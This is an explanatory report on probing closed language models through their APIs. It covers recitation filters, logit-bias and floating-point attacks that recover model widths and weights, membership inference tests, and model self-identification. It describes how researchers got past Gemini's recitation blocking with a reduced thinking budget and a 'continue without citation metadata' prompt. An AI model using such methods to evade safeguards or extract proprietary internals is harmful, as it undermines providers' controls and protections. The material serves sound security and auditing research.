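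A tester can infer even less when the filter doesn't block a text. In early trials by Ahmed and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped returning text after several requests and sent empty responses with a link to Google's page on recitation. The researchers avoided most of this blocking by reducing the model's "thinking budget", the amount of reasoning it does before answering, and telling it to "Continue without citation metadata". They then recovered most of the first Harry Potter book. So even if Gemini writes out a text without being blocked, a tester can't conclude that the text was absent from its training data.

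Gemini's signal is more useful in a comparison. A novelist could ask Gemini to copy out a page of her published book, then a page of similar writing she has never shared. If the API repeatedly stops the first and never the second, Google's system has probably matched the published page to something, but she still wouldn't know whether that was a copy in the training data.

### What a developer could change

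Removing the off switch prevents only the first of the two tests. Training the model differently can't fix the problem either. Differentially private training, for example, adds random noise so that no single document can affect the model much. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the filter is outside the model and works from an exact list. Adding one document to that list can block an output that was allowed before, however much noise was added in training.

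Changing the list itself is more promising. If it contains only public text, as GitHub says of its index, no one can use it to recover a secret. However, the filter then no longer catches private, deleted or externally hosted text that the model may have memorized. Listing only runs of text that occur many times would protect a key that appears once, but the filter would miss the occasional rare passage that the model can recite.

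A developer could also let the model repeat anything already in the user's prompt. This would stop the repetition test from working and let people process their own contracts without interruption. It would weaken copyright protection only slightly, because users would get back text they had supplied. A tester might get round the exemption by scrambling the string and asking the model to put it back in order.

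Removing the filter would stop the leak but allow verbatim copying. The developer would then depend more on deduplication, the removal of repeated passages before training, which reduces memorization. But deduplication can also leak information about the training data. In an experiment on small photographs, Debenedetti and colleagues planted a mislabelled copy of a target image in the training data. If the target was also there, deduplication removed both, and the trained model showed no trace of the planted copy. This let the researchers identify 98% of the targets that were present, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. The attacker must be able to add material to the training data, and the researchers still recommend deduplication because leaving duplicates in poses worse privacy risks.

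The easiest option is to say as little as possible about the filter. Uncertainty about the list makes results from Copilot and Gemini hard to interpret, and a developer could add to that uncertainty by replacing codes such as RECITATION with a generic error. But customers then could not tell why their software had stopped working, and anyone who learned how the filter worked could run the tests as before.

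## Why did providers restrict log-probabilities, and did that stop the attacks?

Filtering memorized text doesn't change the log-probabilities, which until March 2024 could be used to compute part of a commercial model's weights. Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's models through the ordinary API. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, after which the attack needed about fifteen times as many queries. It remained possible wherever customers could still use logit bias to influence which token the model picked.

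### How logits reveal a model's width

A model's last layer turns its hidden state into logits. The hidden state is a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The layer is a table of weights, W, with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that token's row and adds the products. In matrix notation, the logits are W times the hidden state.

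The vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each model computes its 32,000 logits from only a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (2, 2) | Prompt C, hidden state (5, 3) |
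|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mat | 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| sofa | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| roof | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| hat | 2, −1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

An outsider who could see only the logits would notice that column C is the sum of columns A and B. Every new prompt would add a column that is also a weighted sum of A and B, so she could conclude that the width is two without seeing W or any hidden state.

For a real model, she collects the logits for more than h prompts and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the data into independent directions and gives each one a singular value measuring how strongly the data vary in that direction. In exact arithmetic, h of the values would be above zero. Rounding makes the rest tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues estimate h by looking for the largest ratio between one value and the next. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the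 number of large values grew with the number of prompts and stopped at 2,048. The method was off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same decomposition recovers W only up to a linear transformation. If a developer doubled every number in the hidden state and halved every weight in W, the logits would stay the same. More complicated linear transformations can cancel out in the same way, and Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can recover the exact W from the outputs alone.

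### Recovering all the logits from the top five log-probabilities

No commercial API returned logits, but attackers could recover them by combining two features of OpenAI's API. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens.

Call the most likely token R and its logit z_R. The user wants the logit z_i of some unlikely token i, so she adds a bias B that is large enough to bring it into the top five. Each log-probability is a logit minus a shared constant, here called c, so the API returns:

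- for token R, y_R = z_R − c
- for token i, y_i = z_i + B − c

Subtracting one line from the other removes c, which she doesn't know:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(The paper prints a minus sign before B, apparently by mistake.)

In the earlier example, "mat", "sofa" and "roof" had logits of 4, 2 and 1. If an API returns only the top two log-probabilities, "roof" is normally hidden. When the user adds 5 to its logit, "roof" comes first with a log-probability of −0.14 and "mat" comes second with −2.14. The equation then gives −2.14 + 0.14 + 5 = 3, which is the true gap between 4 and 1. The user learns only the gaps between logits, not their absolute values, but this changes the estimate of the width by at most one.

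With five log-probabilities per query, an attacker uses one for the reference token and learns a new logit from each of the other four. This takes 0.25 queries per logit, or 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Finding only the model's width, h, takes fewer queries because it requires the logits of slightly more than h tokens.

A tighter limit on the bias would not have stopped attackers from recovering logits. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on a hypothetical API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. If the top token is "mat", for example, lowering the logit of "roof" by 1 raises the probability of "mat" from 0.844 to 0.867, and the attacker can calculate the probability of "roof" from that increase. This method is much less precise, but it still needs only one query per logit.

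### What the attack revealed about OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
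| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the typical error in the extracted weights was below 0.001, after allowing for the unknown transformation. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

These findings concern the models' architecture, not their training data. Besides the width and the last layer, the researchers could tell which of two common normalization methods ada and babbage use to rescale their hidden states. They see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one, which is not enough for a rival to rebuild the model.

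Log-probabilities can also expose a customer's or provider's hidden instructions. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 7B, an open model. The second model recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. Providers therefore had a reason to limit log-probabilities even if they didn't mind revealing a model's width.

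### A second estimate of the width, and a test for silent updates

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of log-probabilities in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took this as an upper limit and guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many parameters at a time.

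The upper limit is much better supported than the guessed width, because developers often choose widths that aren't powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and some LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 or 6,656. The parameter count is even less well supported, since it depends on both the guessed width and an analogy with other companies' models.

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the method to hold providers to account. W determines which combinations of logits a model can produce, and two different models almost never share the same set of possible combinations. Someone who has recorded enough outputs can therefore check whether a later output fits. They suggest reading the results like this:

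| What changes between two dates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the set of possible combinations | No update |
| The logits only | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| The set of possible combinations, in only a few directions | A LoRA update, a cheap form of fine-tuning that makes limited changes to the weights |
| The whole set of possible combinations | Full fine-tuning |

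Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on saved versions of Pythia-70M from different points in its training. An output from the version at step 120,000 fitted that version but not the ones just before and after it. They did not detect an unannounced change by a commercial provider, and they left the method for detecting LoRA updates to future work. An evaluator could still use such a test to check whether last month's results apply to the model on sale today. The test would reveal further training of the last layer, but not the data used. They thought this benefit outweighed the harm to providers and saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

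A later paper by the same researchers, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), describes a test that is harder to fool. Normalization forces a model's outputs onto a high-dimensional ellipse, so a trusted third party who knew the ellipse could check whether a set of log-probabilities came from the model. To forge a set, an attacker would have to work out the ellipse from the API, which the researchers estimate would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the cost could exceed $16 million, and by a rough extrapolation the calculation would take thousands of years. Learning much more about a large model's last layer would therefore be very expensive, even with log-probabilities available.

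### The API changes of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, OpenAI had already removed an API option that repeated a user's prompt and returned the log-probabilities of its tokens. Carlini and colleagues could have used this option to get many sets of log-probabilities from a single query. Its removal hindered membership inference more, because those tests need the probabilities of text that the tester supplies.

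Google and OpenAI next limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities, in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues had thought of the method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

OpenAI still accepts both settings, but the API now computes the log-probabilities as if the user had set no bias, according to a post in *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user can still make the model choose "roof", but she can't push it into the reported top five, so the reference-token method no longer works.

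The change also affected people who weren't trying to copy OpenAI's weights. One researcher was testing how well OpenAI's models could infer an essay writer's gender or sexual orientation, and used logit bias to read the probabilities of answers outside the top few. That March, all of the researcher's code stopped working. OpenAI had emailed some customers but, by the researcher's account, made no public announcement. The work could continue because the relevant answers were nearly always in the top few. The researcher had heard of no real attempts to steal weights and thought the main effect was to make some research much harder, but on reflection partly accepted the case for reporting the flaw.

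### Recovering logits without log-probabilities

Logit bias reveals logits even when the API returns only text. Morris and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, and then search for the smallest bias that makes it choose a given token instead. That bias equals the difference between the given token's original logit and the highest logit.

In the earlier example, "roof" trails "mat" by 3. Adding a bias of 5 to "roof" makes the model choose it, so the gap is less than 5. With a bias of 2.5, the model still chooses "mat", so the gap is more than 2.5. The model chooses "roof" at 3.75 and 3.125 but "mat" at 2.81, so the gap is between 2.81 and 3.125. Each query halves the remaining range, and the search closes in on 3.

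Carlini and colleagues found a faster method, which biases several tokens at once. The winning token then gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. Their measurements show how much the missing log-probabilities cost an attacker:

| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Queries per logit | Precision (bits) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reference token | Top five | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Bias of −1 | Top one | 1.0 | 6.1 |
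| Search, one token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Fastest search, several tokens at once | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The fastest search needs about fifteen times as many queries as the reference-token method. If costs rose in proportion, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $3,000 instead of $200, which might deter a student but not a competing company.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate a larger increase for the one-token search. They put the cost of collecting enough outputs to identify the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo at $16,384, up from $512 with log-probabilities. They seem to assume eight queries per token, but halving the range to the precision they specify would take about 27, so the method would cost more than they estimate. But the attacker pays most of this only once. After she has h complete sets of logits, she needs only h logits from any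 new prompt to calculate the rest, and she can share the initial sets with others.

Removing logit bias is a much stronger defence. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. Repeated sampling would not work, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would practically never appear. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to the attack. Because customers would lose a useful setting, Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would let customers exclude tokens but not measure how likely they were. Carlini and colleagues also suspect that other settings, such as temperature, might leak logits through a long series of queries.

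A developer could instead mislead the attacker. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding dimensions of random noise too weak to noticeably change its predictions. An attacker who didn't suspect this would conclude that the width was 1,024. A sharp drop in the singular values is therefore good evidence of a model's width only if the developer hasn't tampered with them. Carlini and colleagues also consider a rate limit that caps the number of biased queries per prompt.

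### Rounding errors reveal the missing constant

All these methods recover only the differences between logits, which leaves one shared constant unknown. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that logit bias can reveal this constant too, again from the output tokens alone.

Their method uses the way computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is twice as wide just above 32 as just below. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. If both were lower by 0.125, their probabilities would be the same. Now the attacker adds 2 to the first token and very slightly more than 4 to the second:

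- With logits of 30 and 28, the second total is a tiny amount above 32. The computer rounds it down to 32, and the tokens tie.
- With logits of 29.875 and 27.875, the second total is the same tiny amount above 31.875. The spacing is finer here, so the computer rounds it up, and the second token wins.

If the first token wins ties, the chosen token shows which pair of logits the model had. By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong can recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries if they know the logits' approximate range. Without that knowledge, they needed about 118 API calls on average for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used serving programs.

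They ran these programs on their own servers, and no model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters. The method also requires the same input to always produce exactly the same logits. Finlayson and colleagues saw OpenAI's API return slightly different outputs for identical queries, which could easily spoil such fine comparisons. A simple fix for providers is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they had detected.

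### Inferring numerical precision from one request

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, describes an attack that infers the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. The attack doesn't use logit bias, so the restrictions on logit bias don't stop it.

BF16, a 16-bit format, can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Suppose a model gives three tokens logits of 20.5, 19.25 and 17.875. Their log-probabilities are about −0.307, −1.557 and −2.932, which aren't multiples of 0.125. But adding 20.807 to each one recovers the logits, which are. Zhang and colleagues search for a constant that turns all the log-probabilities into numbers the format can store. Three values could fit a format by chance, but with 20 they could reliably tell four formats apart.

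Researchers found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16. The difference between the OpenAI models suggests that the company made an engineering change between generations. The finding applies only to the logits, because a model can do most of its calculations in one format and convert the results to another at the end.

### What the APIs return now

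Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the official reference page for one of its main interfaces, says that support for settings can vary, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that reasoning models don't support.

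Developers' tests have given less consistent results. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, developers quote an error message that says reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Yet they obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives per token. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4-mini. These failures look more like a fault than a policy, because the API has separate error messages for requests that OpenAI doesn't allow.

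One user tested each setting and reports in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that gpt-5-chat-latest rejected requests for log-probabilities but accepted logit bias and temperature. The text-only search needs those two settings, so it probably still worked on that model, although no one seems to have published an attack on it. OpenAI's reference page lists the model's shutdown date as 23 July 2026. It lists 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the findings about their number format will soon be mainly of historical interest.

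Published evidence suggests that other providers offer less. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues called OpenAI the only major commercial provider that gives access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. That was probably too sweeping, since Zhang and colleagues worked with log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0, but it does suggest that Anthropic returned none. xAI's *Inference API*, the reference page for its Grok models, marks logit bias as unsupported. Anyone studying the training of a current reasoning model will therefore probably have only its text to work from.

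## Can outsiders tell what a model was trained on from text alone?

Text-only tests can often show that a model has memorized the wording of a famous book, but they almost certainly can't do this for an ordinary web page that appeared once in the training data. Restricted interfaces are only part of the reason, because researchers who could see every probability from an open model did little better on such texts.

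### Min-K% Prob

Membership inference is easiest when an API scores text that the user supplies. The best-known test of this kind is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few words the model finds very unlikely, and that a passage from the training data contains fewer of them. The test has three steps:

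1. Get the log-probability of each token in the passage, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep only the k% of tokens with the lowest values. The researchers found that 20% worked best.
3. Average those values, and classify the passage as training data if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose a passage has ten tokens. Eight are easy to predict, with log-probabilities that add up to −2.5, and the other two have log-probabilities of −5 and −6. If training on the passage raised those two to −1.5 and −2, the average over all ten tokens would rise by 0.75, while the Min-K% score, which here averages just those two, would rise by 3.75, from −5.5 to −1.75.

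The test needs the probability the model assigns to every token of a text the tester chose, and OpenAI's API stopped providing this in 2023. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 10,000 excerpts of 512 words from copyrighted books. An API that scores supplied text can do this in 10,000 requests. Without that option, a tester had to send each excerpt one token at a time and use logit bias to force the next token into the reported list, which would take over five million requests. The change to logit bias in March 2024 ended this workaround, but the test was already impractical on a large scale. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is a poor substitute because the test depends on the unlikely ones. Newer variants such as *Gap-K%* (2026) need the same access.

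### What sampling would cost

Without log-probabilities, a tester has to estimate each token's probability by repeated sampling. If the true probability is p and she takes n samples, the typical error, as a fraction of p, is the square root of (1 − p)/(np). To get this down to 10%, she needs:

n = 100 × (1 − p)/p

An outsider would need 100 samples to estimate the probability of a token if that probability is 0.5, 9,900 if it is 0.01, and about 100 million if it is one in a million. At 5,000 requests a minute, collecting 100 million samples would take about two weeks and would measure only one token of one passage.

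Chat models add another difficulty because they may comment on a passage instead of continuing it. The text-only tests that work best therefore use a task that the model should do better if it has seen the text, rather than trying to measure the probabilities of rare outputs.

### Filling in missing names

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) collected passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained only one name, a person's. They masked the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply it. In one passage, the narrator takes questions out of her backpack and silently curses the person whose name is masked for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate", from *Fifty Shades of Grey*.

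The researchers asked GPT-4 to fill in a missing name in 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction, at a total cost of about $400. Answering "Mary" every time would have been right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, working only from the passages, got none right. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 57% on *1984*, but averaged 2.6% on Pulitzer nominees.

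Chang and colleagues could check one result against training data. BERT, an older open model, scored close to zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and they found the novel in BookCorpus, a dataset BERT was trained on.

No such check was possible for GPT-4, and the scores partly reflect how often a book is quoted online. The correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results for phrases from the book was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Many of the phrases from copyrighted books appeared on review sites and in study guides, so a high score is good evidence that the model learned from text from or about the book, but weak evidence that the developer had a complete copy. A low score, like a failed extraction, is even weaker evidence that the developer did not have one.

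### Telling a passage from its paraphrases

In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model had been trained on a book. They took a passage from the book, had another model write three paraphrases, and asked the model under test which of the four was the original. They repeated each question in all 24 possible orders because models tend to favour certain answer positions. They then compared the scores for older books with the scores for books published after the model's training.

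When tested on passages from older books, mostly bestsellers, ChatGPT picked the original text 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked to continue the passages, the same models succeeded at most 8% of the time, so recognizing a text is evidently much easier for a model than reciting it.

These percentages are quiz scores, so 72% doesn't mean that the test detected 72% of the books. A model can also pick out human writing it has never seen. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) gave the quiz to three OpenAI models using books published after each model's training cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31%, GPT-4o Mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. GPT-4o did better on new technical books than ChatGPT had on old bestsellers. The researchers warn that once a model scores above about 96% on unseen text, the quiz may no longer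 separate seen paragraphs from unseen ones. Current models are probably closer to that limit.

They mainly asked whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled text from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books. They measured how well the scores separated older books from newer ones using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4o's AUC on paywalled text was 0.82, while GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were near chance at 0.56 and 0.54.

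The 0.82 figure is based on 19 older books and only five newer ones. Of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book, the older book scored higher in about 78. The 95% confidence interval is 0.60 to 0.96. Parts of two of the newer books were available as drafts before the cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the true separation is larger than 0.82, but then the study has only three clean controls.

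A check for gradual changes in style is somewhat reassuring. When the researchers repeated the test with a false, earlier cutoff, the AUC for individual paragraphs was between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with about 0.64 at the real date. They call their results preliminary, and they disclose that Tim O'Reilly runs the publisher and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. I read the study as moderate evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some paywalled O'Reilly text, which may have come from pirated copies, quotations or users' own questions.

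### Surprising words and sampled continuations

Names are useful because they are hard to guess from context, but many texts contain none. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, extended the method to any word that is hard to predict. They used BERT to find such words, masked them one at a time and asked the model being tested to restore them. If it restored at least two, they classified the passage as memorized.

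They tried this on BookMIA, Shi and colleagues' collection of book excerpts, half from well-known books and half from books published in 2023. With names masked, the test on GPT-4 flagged 75% of the passages from well-known books, and 82% of the passages it flagged came from those books. When GPT-4 was asked to continue the text instead, only 57% of the flags were correct. The results with masked names imply that the test also wrongly flagged about 16% of the passages from the 2023 books, which is far too many to support an accusation about a single text.

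Other researchers have tried to estimate something like a probability from ordinary output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the first part of a text, samples several continuations and measures how many word sequences they share with the actual continuation. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PETAL, which compares meanings. If the text has "sofa" and the model writes "couch", PETAL treats "sofa" as fairly likely. The same paper reports that earlier text-only attacks worked well on fine-tuning data but poorly on pretraining data.

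In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026), Yi and Li propose a new way of sampling and scoring because earlier text-only methods carried over poorly from one kind of text to another. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates probabilities for whole words, so the tester doesn't need to know how the model splits text into tokens. These methods can at best approximate the numbers that a restricted API doesn't return, and those numbers often reveal very little.

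### Near-chance results with full access

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks, including Min-K%, on the open Pythia models. They had access to every token's probability. They also had proper controls, because the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, includes a test set that its makers drew from the same sources and kept out of training.

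Except on GitHub code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% scored 0.51 for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues had reported 0.67 on Wikipedia text for a closely related version of that model, but their controls were articles about events after 2022. A 2026 paper, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, still reports Min-K% scores between 0.50 and 0.58 on Pythia for Wikipedia, web pages and medical papers.

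Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. First, developers usually train on most texts about once, in a huge dataset, so one text leaves only a faint trace. When the researchers tested models that had gone through their data several times, the attacks improved with each pass. Second, the model had already seen much of the "unseen" test text in its training data. In the average Wikipedia passage from the test set, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, and for arXiv papers the figure was 39.3%.

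Overlap also makes a positive result harder to interpret. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high score can't prove that a particular record was in the training data, because the model may have learned from a near copy.

### Tests that detect dates

Many of the better results came from comparing old texts with new ones. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how misleading this can be in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They built simple classifiers that looked only at the words or dates in a text and never queried a model, then ran them on eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. The classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight, including these four:

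| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier with no model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, adjacent months | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' dataset, checking whether a passage mentioned any date after 2022 beat the best attack. Narrowing the date gap between training texts and unseen texts to a single month made the two groups more alike, but differences remained. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences of this kind in six datasets and recommended assigning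 texts to the two groups at random before training.

Because of these results, we can't tell from a high score on such a dataset whether the test detected training or merely the age of the text. The models may still have seen the older texts. This problem affects the 82% for GPT-4 on BookMIA, and Das and colleagues expected the books in *DE-COP* to have the same flaw, although they didn't test them.

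Rosenblat and colleagues reply that *DE-COP* is less exposed to this problem, because each question compares a passage with paraphrases of itself, which share its names, dates and subject. This is reasonable, but old-fashioned prose may still be easier to tell from a modern machine paraphrase. Duarte and colleagues gave the quiz to ten people, who scored slightly better on the new books, whereas the models did better on the old ones. However, some of the ten weren't native English speakers and may have struggled with the older books' formal style.

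### The missing false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a court that a developer used her book, an author must show that her test result would be unlikely if it hadn't. She could check directly by training the same model many times without the book and seeing how often the test still flags the book, but an outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do this. Testing other books instead doesn't solve the problem, since hers may be easier to predict than they are even if the model wasn't trained on it.

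They suggest three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. An author can insert a random string, called a canary, into her text before publishing it. If she picks the string from 1,000 equally likely ones, a model that wasn't trained on her text has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it above the other 999. She can also watermark the text by hiding a random pattern in it. Or she can extract a long passage of her text from the model, which no model would produce by luck.

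Canaries and watermarks help only authors who added them to their text before a model was trained on it, and ranking 1,000 random strings is much easier with log-probabilities than without. Extraction needs only text, so it is the strongest of the three methods for most users of a closed model, although it works mainly on heavily memorized books.

### Stronger attacks

Weak results could also mean that researchers had used weak tests. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) had developed a much better test, an attack called LiRA, for other kinds of model. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. It was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

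Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled LiRA up to language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained reference models of up to a billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked on pretrained models, so membership inference is possible in principle. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, even though the researchers controlled the training data and could train as many models as their computing resources allowed.

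*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar result with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. With a cap on the share of false accusations, its test identified only 48 of 1,982 arXiv papers as training data. Training had a measurable effect on the model, but the tests largely failed to detect it. They did better on short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, provided the controls came from the same site.

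### What the missing probabilities would add

Ravichander and colleagues compared tests with and without probabilities on Llama-2-70B, an open model, again using BookMIA:

| Test | Needs probabilities | Flags that were correct | Suspect passages found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Masked names | No | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| Masked unlikely words | No | 64.9% | 8.5% |
| Average over all tokens | Yes | 96.5% | 9.7% |
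| Min-K%, lowest 5% | Yes | 99.5% | 10.0% |

Taken at face value, the results show that access to probabilities cuts the share of wrong flags from about a quarter to almost nothing. But word counts alone separate the old and new books in BookMIA, so some of that advantage may come from detecting a book's age more accurately. Duan and colleagues' experiment is a better guide for ordinary texts. Min-K% performed close to chance in that experiment, which used full probabilities and fair controls, so restoring log-probabilities to a commercial API would add little support to a claim about one article that appeared once in the training data. They would help more with text that appeared many times.

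The restrictions probably hinder outsiders most when they ask about a large collection, such as a newspaper's archive. An AUC of 0.55 is useless for one article. If the scores follow a bell curve, it means training texts score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than other texts. Across 1,000 archive articles and 1,000 controls, that difference would be about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea by combining evidence from many short passages to list suspect documents, while capping the expected share of false accusations.

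The newspaper could score the 2,000 articles with a few thousand requests if it had log-probabilities. Scores from text alone would be noisier, so it would need more articles or many more samples. In either case, its controls would have to match its archive closely, because a small difference in date or style adds up across 1,000 articles just as a trace of training does.

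## What does a model's statement of its own identity show?

The simplest way to investigate a closed model is to ask it its name and who made it. The answer mostly shows what its developer taught it to say and is weak evidence about the training data. A model may call itself ChatGPT because the name appeared on web pages in its training data. Even if a model names its maker correctly, it may have been trained on another company's outputs.

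### Where the name comes from

A model has no separate record of its origin. It answers a question about its name the same way it answers any other question, with words that its training and input make likely.

The simplest way to give a model its name is a line in the system prompt, which the model then repeats. That line is normally absent when a programmer uses the API with her own instructions. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects public reports of models giving wrong names. In two of them, GPT-4, used through the API, called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

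Identity training instead puts the name into the model's weights. During post-training, the developer trains the model on questions such as "Who are you?" paired with the answers it wants. Companies rarely publish these examples, but the non-profit research institute Ai2 describes its own in *Tulu 3* (2024), its account of post-training an open model of that name. Ai2 wrote 24 such prompts and repeated them to make 240. These were about one in 3,900 of the 939,344 prompts in the stage where the model learns to imitate example answers. Ai2 also filtered its datasets for keywords such as "OpenAI", presumably to keep the model from learning a rival's name.

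Even this few identity examples can have odd side effects. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Tülu 3 also credits other developers' models to Ai2. They count 220 identity examples instead of 240, perhaps because the keyword filter removed some. More broadly, they find that models learn accidental patterns from narrow sets of examples, so identity training can itself lead a model to make false statements about which developer made a model.

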